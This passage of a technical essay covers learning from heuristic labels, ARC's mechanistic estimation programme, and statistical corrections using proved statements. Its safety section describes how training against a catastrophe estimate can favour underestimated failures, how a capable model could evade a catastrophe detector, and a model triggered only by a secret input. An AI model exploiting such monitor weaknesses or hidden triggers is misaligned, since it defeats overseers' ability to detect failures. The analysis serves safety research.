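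A label of 0 can thus mean that the goal is false or merely that the search did not find a proof. Suppose 90% of the goals in some class are true and the prover proves 30% of those. Then 27% of the labels are 1, and a network that cannot distinguish the goals learns to output 0.27 under squared loss or cross-entropy. This is the correct probability that the search will succeed, which the prover needs in order to choose where to search next, but it is 0.63 lower than the probability that the goal is true.

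The distinction also answers the earlier objection to labeling both an open statement and its negation 0. They cannot both be false, but a prover can easily fail to prove either. If a goal appears in several searches, the dataset keeps only one example, from a successful search if there is one, so more searching can raise a label from 0 to 1 but never lower it. By contrast, a new argument can move a heuristic label in either direction.

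*Leanabell-Prover* (2025) trains a language model to write entire proofs in Lean, a formal language with its own proof checker. An attempt earns the success reward if Lean accepts the whole proof and the failure reward otherwise, even if the only problem was that checking took too long. The training algorithm, GRPO, makes several attempts at each statement and compares their rewards with the group's average. If one of eight attempts succeeds, training makes that proof more likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the rewards for that statement.

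AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, also estimates how well it will do on goals it has not yet proved. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), its network has one output that ranks possible next steps and another that estimates the expected return, or total future reward, from the current state to the end of the proof. Both outputs guide the search. Like TacticToe's estimate, the expected return is about the prover's performance, so a low value is not evidence that a goal is false, since a true statement with only very long proofs could correctly receive a low value.

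### Estimates in general and heuristic labels

Most of these results are about estimated labels in general. Networks can learn well from accurate simulated labels, and taking more votes does not remove a bias in majority labels. The same should be true of heuristic labels, because the underlying statistics do not depend on where the labels came from.

There is much less evidence about training on independence estimates. On c17 and in *GRANNITE*, they served as competing predictions, not as training targets. A network trained on them might smooth out some of their errors, but it seems more likely to copy them, because gate-by-gate propagation is a simple local rule and graph networks also compute by passing information from one gate to the next. Such a network could reach a very low training loss and still estimate more than twice the true power for the floating-point multiplier. Nobody appears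 to have tested this, although a developer could easily produce both simulated and propagated labels for the same circuits.

That experiment would still not show how often heuristic labels fail on unproved statements. Simulating circuits shows which estimates are badly wrong, but nobody knows how many open conjectures are like the fixed-point adder and how many are like the floating-point multiplier.

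## Training a network to lower an estimate of its own failures

ARC's own plan also involves training on heuristic estimates, but the unproved statement is about the network being trained, such as "on inputs from distribution D, this network causes a catastrophe less than once in a billion runs". As with the large circuits discussed earlier, checking every input would take too much computation. ARC wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from the network's weights and then adjust them to lower the estimate. This is the closest its programme comes to using heuristic estimates as a training signal.

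ARC describes a simple version of the scheme in which a model M produces an output M(x) for each input x. A catastrophe detector C, perhaps a group of language models that investigates the output, returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if not. Training adjusts the input distribution D to raise the average of C(M(x)) and adjusts M to lower it.

If catastrophes are rare, knowing how the network works can make it possible to estimate this average with far less computation than random sampling requires. Suppose C returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, each with probability 10⁻⁶, and an analysis of M and D gives reason to treat the conditions as independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then about 10⁻¹⁸. Observing one would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs, but about three million are enough to roughly estimate the three separate probabilities. But if the conditions tend to occur together,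 the 10⁻¹⁸ estimate could be far too low.

### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that a method working from a network's structure can estimate anything that random sampling can, and at least as well. ARC calls such methods mechanistic. It has not formally defined the word, but its *A Mike's-Eye View* gives the working rule that a mechanistic method never assumes unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Mechanistic estimates are therefore deductive estimates applied to neural networks.

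In a first version of the principle, every network architecture has an estimator G, and every setting of the network's parameters has an explanation π, whose length is at most proportional to the number of parameters. Given π and any tolerance ε, G must meet three conditions:

- It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what 1/ε² random runs would achieve on average.
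- It is mechanistic.

This version has a loophole, because π could contain the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input c, which π cannot depend on, and requiring G to be accurate on average over random values of c.

ARC's argument for the principle starts from a circuit with 100 input bits. Assuming independence gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, a difference too large to be chance. Sampling would reveal it after about 10,000 runs. If the difference arises because gates share inputs, π can identify those gates. If instead only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit just happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations, π can indicate that the other bits don't matter, and G can run the 1,024 cases. With time for only 512, G would run those and assume that half of the rest output 1. Its expected squared error would be about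 1/8,192, a quarter of the 1/2,048 expected from 512 random runs.

Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold. They point out that, if it is true, one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of the networks' strategies, without having them play.

But matching sampling is a weak guarantee for rare failures. A failure with a small probability p has a variance of about p, so the principle allows a squared error of about ε²p. An estimate of 0 has a squared error of p², which is within this limit whenever p is below ε². With a million runs, an estimator could satisfy the principle and still return 0 for every failure rarer than one in a million. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will greatly outperform it on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones. The plan depends on this additional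 assumption.

The plan also requires finding the explanation π. In the "train and explain" version of the principle, a second algorithm monitors training and builds π alongside the network, using at most a constant multiple of the training time. ARC considers even a doubling of that time a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

### Wide random networks

In their May 2026 paper, Wu and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons, which alternate between multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and applying a non-linear function to each number in the result. By default this function was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Every layer had the same width n, and the weights were drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The task was to take one particular set of weights and estimate the average of each output over normally distributed inputs, without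 running the network.

Cumulant propagation goes through the network layer by layer, tracking cumulants up to order K and approximating ReLU by polynomials. It needed two refinements to keep the error falling as the width n increased. The first concerns cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. The algorithm calculates variances more carefully than covariances, because a neuron's variance does not shrink as the network gets wider, while the covariance of two different neurons in a wide random network is typically only about 1/√n. The second, used when K is odd, tracks one extra number that summarises the cumulants of the next order. With these refinements, the mean squared error fell roughly as 1/nᴷ.

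Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, their best algorithm can reach the same error as sampling in about 1/n of the time, provided the target error is small enough. They also tested the algorithms on ReLU networks of width 256, comparing errors at equal numbers of arithmetic operations. The best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less with four. With eight layers, the algorithms did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. They generally compared less favourably in actual running time, which Wu and colleagues attribute largely to inefficient code.

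The weakness at depth led ARC to set up a public contest with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Contestants use any method they like to estimate the average activations of random networks within a fixed limit on arithmetic operations. When ARC announced the contest, it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

The first phase of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge used networks 256 wide and 32 layers deep. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to the organisers' AIcrowd post, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's unofficial digest compiled with help from a language model, reports that one team reduced the error of third-order cumulant propagation by 77%, but still had about eight times the squared error of a method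 that runs the network on a carefully spaced set of inputs.

The organisers chose networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep for the second phase to make cumulant methods more competitive. Submissions for this phase close on 17 October 2026. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows at most in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. For K = 3, changing L/n from 32/256 to 16/1,024 would lower this bound by a factor of 512.

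The first-phase results are evidence against cumulant propagation as a general replacement for sampling. They don't refute the matching sampling principle, which is only that some mechanistic method would do as well as sampling. The principle is hard to refute anyway, because "mechanistic" has no formal definition. ARC has had success with other problems, such as the permanents of random matrices, in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*. The methods there alternate between an exact calculation and a simplification that keeps the next calculation manageable.

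### Rare outputs

ARC first studied rare outputs in language models. In a 2025 paper, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often small language models produce particular outputs that are too rare to find by random sampling. Searching for inputs that lead to the output worked best. Methods based on the model's internal activations did less well but, according to the talk *Low probability estimation*, still beat random sampling. The team then moved to simpler networks with random weights.

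To create rare events in these networks, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The networks had a width of 256 and four hidden layers, and the budget was equivalent to 5,695 random runs. Naive sampling does worse than always guessing 0 if the probability is below 1 in 5,695, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. At a hundredth of that probability, naive sampling's typical error is ten times the true probability, while third-order cumulant propagation had a typical error of less than 30%. Cumulant propagation remained the best method down to probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

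Two of the alternatives used samples to estimate summary statistics of the numbers entering the threshold, then extrapolated to the rare event. One fitted a normal distribution, much as one of Gabriel Wu and Hilton's methods did. The other also used the third cumulant and was more accurate. Cumulant propagation outperformed both, so it must have calculated the third cumulants more accurately than sampling could.

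At low enough probabilities, no method did significantly better than guessing 0. This limits what training could achieve, because training cannot lower an estimate that is already 0. The 10⁻¹⁸ in ARC's example is ten orders of magnitude below the range in which cumulant propagation had an advantage.

### A first training experiment

Wu and colleagues also trained a network on mechanistic estimates of its loss. The aim was to make a student network of width 8 imitate a random teacher network of width 16, both with four hidden layers. For an output A of the teacher and the corresponding output B of the student, the loss is

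E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Covariance propagation estimates every term on the right, and training adjusts the student's weights to lower the resulting estimate of the loss. For comparison, another student was trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the loss from a fresh batch of random inputs at each step. A batch of 36 inputs required about the same computation as one mechanistic estimate.

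After 256 steps, both students had partly learned to imitate the teacher, but the mechanistic method was slightly less efficient. Wu and colleagues suggest that this may be because their guarantees hold only for random networks, and training makes the student less random. They also note that the mechanistic estimate's error is entirely bias, while the sampled estimate's is entirely variance. Sampling errors partly cancel over many steps, but a bias can keep pushing the weights in the same direction.

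We can see the effect by applying the same algorithm to a much smaller case. Suppose the teacher outputs ReLU(z), where z is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the student outputs s × ReLU(z), where training can adjust s. The true loss is (1 − s)²/2, so s = 1 is perfect. The algorithm calculates the variance of ReLU(z) correctly as 0.341, but its approximation for the covariance between two different neurons gives 0.25, although these two neurons are identical and their covariance is also 0.341. The estimated loss is therefore

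0.5 + 0.5s² − 0.818s

The estimate is smallest at s = 0.818. Moving from s = 1 to s = 0.818 lowers the estimate from 0.182 to 0.165 but raises the true loss from 0 to 0.017. The approximation works well for wide random networks because the covariances between different neurons are small, but training a student to imitate a teacher creates large covariances.

### Fitting an estimate and minimising it

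A learner trained on fixed heuristic labels learns only their systematic errors. When training minimises an estimate, random errors can also do harm, because training favours networks whose estimates are too low.

Suppose 1,000 networks each fail 1% of the time, and each estimate is too high or too low by a random factor, typically about two. The lowest estimate will be around 0.11%. A developer who picks the network with that estimate will think it is nine times safer than it is. A learner trained on the logarithms of the same estimates would settle on the correct 1%.

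In that example, the developer ends up with a network no worse than the others. But minimising an estimate can also make the network more dangerous. This can happen with the gate-by-gate independence rules, which misjudged the earlier circuit with a shared input.

Now suppose a network fails only if a certain group of internal signals are all 1, and each signal is 1 half the time. We can compare two versions of the network:

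| Version | Estimated failure rate | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated signals | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 |
| Eleven copies of one signal | 1/2,048 | 1/2 |

Training against the estimate would favour the second version, halving the estimate while multiplying the true failure rate by 512. This could happen without any search for flaws in the estimator, because copying a signal might be the easiest way to lower the estimate. If a developer instead used the second version's estimate as a fixed label, the learner would output the wrong number, but the network being estimated would be no more likely to fail.

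The general relationship follows from a line of algebra. Let P(θ) be the true failure probability of a network with parameters θ, and e(θ) the estimate minus P(θ). If training finds the parameters θ̂ with the lowest estimate, and θ\* are the parameters of the safest network available, then

P(θ̂) ≤ P(θ\*) + e(θ\*) − e(θ̂)

The network can be much worse than the safest one if e(θ̂) is far below 0. This can happen even if the estimator is accurate on average, because training may find a single network whose failure rate is badly underestimated. The theorems of Wu and colleagues limit the average error over random weights, so they don't rule this out.

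### ARC's answer

ARC's plan therefore calls for an estimator that stays accurate under this pressure. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View* proposes monitoring the network during training, detecting structure as it forms, and passing it to the estimator as advice. In the example with eleven signals, the advice would be that the signals are copies. This would raise the estimate from 1/2,048 to 1/2, so training would no longer favor that version.

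The copies could be impossible to find in a finished network if its weights were scrambled. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what its inputs and outputs reveal. Observing each training step might reveal the copies as they form, and might likewise reveal facts as the network learns them. If every new fact is also added to the advice, the estimator has access to any new fact the network uses in a harmful plan.

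The monitoring algorithm does not exist yet. Particular high-order cumulants can become important in a trained network, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests that advice could identify them and change slightly with each training step. One idea is to describe a structured random process that would typically produce the network's weights. According to a footnote, this idea needs changing if the network first computes a one-way function of its weights, because the important structure might then be in the function's output.

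ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second layer of weights. Cumulant propagation is not expected to work on these networks, because the most important cumulants may not be the low-order ones. ARC instead plans to learn a compact description of the network during training and calculate the estimate from it. ARC reported in 2025 that it had not yet found an efficient way to do this calculation in general.

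Even the "train and explain" principle, under which every training algorithm has a suitable explaining algorithm, would not fully cover training against an estimate. When training minimises the estimate, the explaining algorithm is part of the training algorithm, because its advice affects every step. A developer would need an explaining algorithm that stays accurate on the networks produced by minimising its own estimates, and the principle does not guarantee that one exists. The principle also requires accuracy only on average over the random choices made in training.

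### Obstacles beyond the estimator

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, examined the programme's difficulties in a sequence of posts, *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View* replies that the posts predate much of what ARC now considers central, including the concrete problems that came out of the matching sampling principle. This is a fair answer to criticism of the older plan, but ARC concedes in its recent writing that several serious obstacles remain.

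One problem is the choice of inputs. ARC gives the example of a model that acts catastrophically only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a number that nobody knows how to factorise. Training could remove this behaviour only if the training distribution included inputs that nobody can produce. Ordinary inputs raise a different problem, because reasoning about the model's weights cannot show how often people ask for help with homework. ARC is willing to learn such frequencies from samples, because training has optimised the model to look safe but has not optimised the outside world. Relying on samples would not be safe if somebody had poisoned the data.

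The catastrophe detector C is another obstacle. A model more capable than C could learn to produce catastrophic outputs that C accepts, and even a perfect estimate of how often C returns 1 would miss them. ARC hopes to add an anomaly detector A, which returns 1 if an output passes C for an unusual reason, and to train the model to lower the average of max(C, A). However, according to *A Mike's-Eye View*, this idea is mostly on hold, and nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

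He also admits that, in its search for structure, ARC does not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and he would regard continued failure to find one as a huge red flag. Until ARC finds one, developers have no tested way to tell whether a falling estimate means that a trained network has become safer.

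## Correcting and testing the labels with proved statements

Heuristic labels for mathematical statements have an advantage over estimates of a network's rarest failures because proofs settle some of the statements. A developer can compare the labels of settled statements with their truth values and use the average error to correct the other labels. A few hundred proofs can be enough to correct thousands of labels, but only if the errors on settled statements are typical of the rest.

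### Correcting an average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the method for scientists who have many machine predictions but few measurements. With heuristic labels G as the predictions and truth values Y as the measurements, it estimates the fraction of statements that are true as

corrected rate = average of G over all statements + average of (Y − G) over the settled statements

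Suppose a developer has 10,000 statements with an average label of 0.70. They pick 400 at random, settle them all, and find that Y − G averages −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The labels are too high on average, so the corrected rate is 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the random choice of statements. The standard error, or typical size of the resulting error, is about 0.4/√400 = 0.02. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.61 to 0.69, which excludes the original 0.70.

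An estimate from the 400 proof labels alone would also be right on average, but its standard error would be √(0.65 × 0.35/400), or about 0.024. Reducing this to 0.02 would take about 570 proofs in total, so the heuristic labels help as much as about 170 extra proofs. If the heuristic labels were good enough for the standard deviation of Y − G to be 0.2, they would help as much as nearly 1,900 extra proofs.

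Bad labels do not bias the corrected rate, because any average error in the first term cancels in the second. They only make it less precise. In a review of the method, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, show that when only a small fraction of cases is settled, the corrected rate is more precise than proof labels alone if

Var(G) < 2 Cov(Y, G)

This condition is the reverse of the earlier one for a learner to be more accurate than its labels. If a learner can improve on the labels by averaging them over a group of similar-looking statements, using those labels makes the correction noisier within that group. For example, the earlier estimator assigned 0s and 1s blindly within each class. In either class, Y alone has a variance of 0.09 and Y − G has a variance of 0.18, so using the labels doubles the variance.

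A follow-up paper, *PPI++* (2023), addresses this by giving the heuristic labels an adjustable weight λ between 0 and 1:

average of Y over the settled statements + λ × (average of G over all statements − average of G over the settled statements)

Setting λ = 0 uses only the proof labels, and setting λ = 1 applies the full correction. The method chooses λ from the data, and *PPI++* describes the result as "essentially never worse" than either extreme. But with very few proofs, λ is hard to estimate. Song and colleagues cite a result for normally distributed data that the method improves on using n measurements alone only if the correlation between Y and G exceeds 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.05 for 400 settled statements and 0.41 for eight.

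### Correcting a learner

Correcting the overall average may not help a model at all. In the earlier two-class example, labels of 0.5 have an average error of 0 across all statements, although they are off by 0.4 in each class. The correction therefore has to enter the training loss, where it can differ from class to class. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, propose such a loss. If ℓ(f, y) is the penalty for output f and target y, it is

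average of ℓ(f, G) over all statements + average of [ℓ(f, Y) − ℓ(f, G)] over the settled statements

If the labels are perfect, the second average is 0 and the model learns from all 10,000 statements. If they are useless, the two averages of ℓ(f, G) roughly cancel, leaving the loss on the proof labels.

Swapping in the 400 proof labels without correcting the loss would have much less effect, because only 4% of the targets would change. In the example, the swap would lower the average target from 0.70 to 0.698, whereas the corrected loss lowers the model's average output to 0.65. Zhu and colleagues report that their loss outperformed standard training on mixed labels in image classification and in object detection for self-driving cars.

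We can also write the correction as a change to the targets, as *DeDPO* (2026) does for a method of training image generators on people's preferences. Unsettled statements keep the target G, and each settled statement gets

G + (N/n)(Y − G)

where N is the number of all statements and n the number of settled ones. Here N/n is 25, so a statement with a label of 0.7 gets a target of 8.2 if it is proved and −16.8 if it is disproved. Averaged over many similar statements, these extreme targets produce the right correction. But if a learner can recognise an individual settled statement, it can lower its cross-entropy loss without limit by moving its output towards 0 or 1, as with the impossible label of −0.2 earlier. Under squared loss, with outputs confined to between 0 and 1, it would memorise the settled answers and leave the other statements uncorrected. The correction spreads only to statements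 that the learner treats alike.

The correction also becomes noisier as the learner distinguishes more classes. With 50 equally common classes, each has about eight settled statements. Suppose the labels in a class are off by b = 0.05 on average, and the individual errors have a standard deviation of s = 0.4. The correction removes b² = 0.0025 from the expected squared error but adds s²/n, which is 0.02 for n = 8. Full correction reduces the expected squared error only when a class has more than s²/b² = 64 settled statements.

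Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, suggest making part of the correction. In this simple case, the best fraction to apply is b²/(b² + s²/n), which gives the following expected squared errors:

| Settled statements in the class | No correction | Full correction | Best fraction | Error with best fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0025 | 0.0200 | 11% | 0.0022 |
| 64 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 50% | 0.0013 |
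| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.0004 | 86% | 0.0003 |

The developer does not know b, so Frankel and colleagues estimate the relevant quantities and adjust the correction during training. They report better results than earlier methods in training language models with few human labels. *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) keeps the full correction and adjusts only λ during training. This method did better than the alternatives when the source of the labels performed badly on one subgroup, much as the simplest prime estimate fails for every odd k. None of these experiments used heuristic labels for unproved statements.

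### Which statements get settled

All of this assumes that the settled statements are a random sample, but in mathematics they are not. In the earlier example, the 100 statements "there are infinitely many primes x for which x + k is also prime" all have a heuristic label of 1. The 50 statements for odd k are easy to disprove, and nobody has settled any of the 50 for even k. The average error on the settled statements is −1, so the corrected rate is 1 − 1 = 0. If the statements for even k are all true, as mathematicians believe, the true rate is 0.5, and the correction has changed the estimate from 0.5 too high to 0.5 too low.

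The correction can also move the labels in the wrong direction from the start. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 statements of the form "this equation has no solution" involve an algebraic structure that makes proofs possible. The estimator overlooks this structure, so the average label is 0.70 both for these statements and for the other 8,000. If 95% of the structured statements and 60% of the others are true, the overall rate is 0.67, and the labels are slightly too high. But if all 400 settled statements come from the structured group, their average error is +0.25, and the correction raises the estimated rate to 0.95. The standard error would be only about 0.01, so the developer would be confident in an estimate much worse than the original 0.70.

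Training on the corrected loss makes the problem worse for a learner that can tell the two groups apart. The structured group contains a fifth of the statements but all the settled ones, so its correction is multiplied by five. Under squared loss, the learner's best output for this group would be 0.70 + 5 × 0.25 = 1.95.

The standard remedy is to weight each settled statement by one over its probability of being settled. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines such weights with a model of the outcomes, for cases where selection depends only on features the developer can observe. Suppose mathematicians had settled 380 of the structured statements and 20 of the others. The weights would be about 5 and 400, and the corrected rate would average 0.67. Its standard error would be about 0.09, three times the error of the original labels, because it would depend heavily on those 20 statements.

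If nobody has settled any of the 8,000, there are no results to reweight. Their true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.99. Reweighting requires every kind of case to have some chance of being labelled, a condition statisticians call positivity. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) discusses outcomes that are observed only after certain expert decisions, and notes that learning without positivity typically requires strong assumptions to justify extrapolating. In mathematics, the assumption would be that the labels err in the same way on statements with and without the structure that proofs rely on. This is hard to defend because overlooked structure is a main reason for the errors.

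Even among statements with the same features, true and false ones can have different chances of being settled. A single counterexample refutes a "for all" statement, while a true one needs a proof. Suppose half of the "for all" statements in some class are true, and mathematicians settle 60% of the false ones but only 10% of the true ones. Then about 14% of the settled statements are true. The correction would therefore lower correct labels of 0.5 to 0.14, and for the negations of the same statements it would raise correct labels of 0.5 to 0.86.

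Song and colleagues tested this kind of selection on 46,418 housing prices by making prices above a cutoff 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to be in the labelled sample. Every method they tried was biased, including using only the labelled cases, and the bias generally grew as the selection got stronger. Comparing the features of settled and unsettled statements would not reveal the problem, because the truth values of the unsettled statements are unknown.

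Choosing statements at random does not solve this if the developer can settle only some of them. If the developer tries to prove 2,000 random statements and succeeds for 400, those 400 are still a selected sample.

The estimator also has to label settled statements without using their proofs. Given a proof, an estimator that respects proofs would return the exact truth value, so every error would be 0 and the correction would be 0 too. Hints that mathematicians found on the way to a proof cause a milder version of the problem. If the estimator receives them only for settled statements, its errors will be smaller on those statements than on the rest, and the correction will be too weak.

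For a similar reason, a developer who uses some proofs to improve the estimator needs different proofs to correct it. In one test, Song and colleagues made the correction with 1,000 labelled cases that the model had already been trained on. For two of the quantities, intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so only about half the time. A purely deductive estimator is safer in this respect because it doesn't learn from outcomes, although the people who choose its arguments might learn from them.

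### Smaller instances

A developer can get a random sample by testing the estimator on problems small enough to solve exactly. A circuit with 20 input bits has about a million possible inputs, so the developer can draw such circuits at random and find the exact answer for each by running it on every input. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.4, about 250 circuits are enough to put an average error of 0.05 two standard errors from zero.

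A developer could also use small instances to study selection, by running an automated prover on statements whose truth values are already known and measuring how often it settles true and false ones. In the "for all" example, knowing the rates of 10% and 60% would justify weights of 10 and 5/3, which restore the correct rate of 0.5.

Both uses assume that larger instances behave like small ones. For a³ + b³ = c³, the simple method predicts only about one solution with a up to 100, so finding none would be only weak evidence against it. Conversely, the independence estimate for the last digits of consecutive primes is badly wrong for the first 100 million primes but seems to be right in the limit. A correction based on the small cases would be far too strong for primes around 10¹⁰⁰.

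Extreme labels are difficult to test at any size. If a thousand statements labelled almost exactly 1 are all true, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of such labels are wrong. For a statement about all whole numbers, the label is meant to predict whether the statement holds for every one of them, which checking small cases cannot confirm.

### Conjectures settled after the labels were fixed

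Another test is to record the labels and their arguments on a certain date, wait for mathematicians to settle some of the statements, and check the labels against the results. This has an advantage over testing on old theorems, because nobody could have chosen the arguments with the answers in mind. People who knew the answers have spent decades refining the estimates for famous equations.

The conjectures that get settled are still a selected group, and the selection changes over time. If counterexamples turn up within a year but proofs take decades, nearly all the early results will be refutations, and well-calibrated labels will look much too high. Results may also be scarce. With a hundred settled conjectures labelled around 0.9, the standard error of their truth rate would be about 0.03, which is too large to distinguish 0.9 from 0.93. The test is least informative about statements such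 as those about a patternless function f, which may never have a proof.

### ARC's proposed test set

Christiano and colleagues proposed a test that does not require truth values. Each item would consist of a quantity X, an informal heuristic argument about it, and the estimate μ that the argument supports. For example, X could be the number of twin primes below 2²⁵⁶, with a corrected estimate of around 5 × 10⁷². Nobody could count them, but number theorists would be very surprised if the estimate had to be revised substantially. To pass, an estimator has to accept some formal version of the argument and return a value close to μ, even if someone adds misleading arguments.

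A designer could make an estimator pass any fixed list of test items by writing the expected answers into it. Christiano and colleagues therefore planned to publish a longer list of examples and keep a large private test set for evaluating proposed estimators. As alternatives, they mention looking for an estimator too simple to contain the answers or judging informally whether an estimator would work for new claims.

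As of October 2026, ARC does not appear to have released the longer list or reported results on the private set. ARC's public contest with AIcrowd is not a substitute, since it covers only random neural networks.

Such a test set would show whether an estimator reproduces arguments that mathematicians find convincing, but not how often those arguments are right. For example, an item based on the simple argument about cubes would reward an estimator for predicting a solution that does not exist. Christiano and colleagues would avoid most items like this by choosing estimates that they would be very surprised to see revised, but this also excludes the less certain labels that a developer most needs to check. It is also hard to verify that an estimator passes, because its estimate must withstand every possible set of misleading arguments and testers can try only some.

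### Labels that move in a predictable direction

The correction from proved statements is the average change in a label when the new argument is a proof. A developer can measure the same average for weaker arguments, which are available for many more statements. This measurement applies ARC's principle of unpredictable errors to an average over the developer's own statements.

Suppose the developer draws 1,000 unsettled statements at random, doubles the time spent searching for arguments, and finds that the average label falls from 0.70 to 0.62. If the individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is about 0.01, so the fall is clearly not due to chance. Until the developer can extend the search to the other statements, it should lower their labels by about 0.08 too. The developer can sample at random here because every statement can receive a longer search, whether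 or not it has a proof.

This test would flag the default label of 0 for "for all" statements, because that label can only rise. If a longer search raises a tenth of these labels from 0 to 1, 0.1 would have been a better starting label for the group.

The size of the changes is informative too. If nobody can predict the change from an old label G₀ to a new label G₁, then

average of (G₁ − G₀)² = average of G₀(1 − G₀) − average of G₁(1 − G₁)

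The right-hand side is the reduction in uncertainty. For example, if labels of 0.5 move to 0.9 or 0.1 equally often, both sides equal 0.16. Labels that swing repeatedly between 0.1 and 0.9 move a lot without becoming more certain, which would suggest that someone is selecting the arguments or that the estimator overreacts to them.

However, labels can be stable and wrong, and an estimator that always returns 0.5 passes both checks. The test also detects only the errors that the longer search uncovers. For a³ + b³ = c³, checking any finite number of cases leaves the label for "there is a solution" at 1, so the label would look stable until somebody supplied the identity that lowers it to 0.
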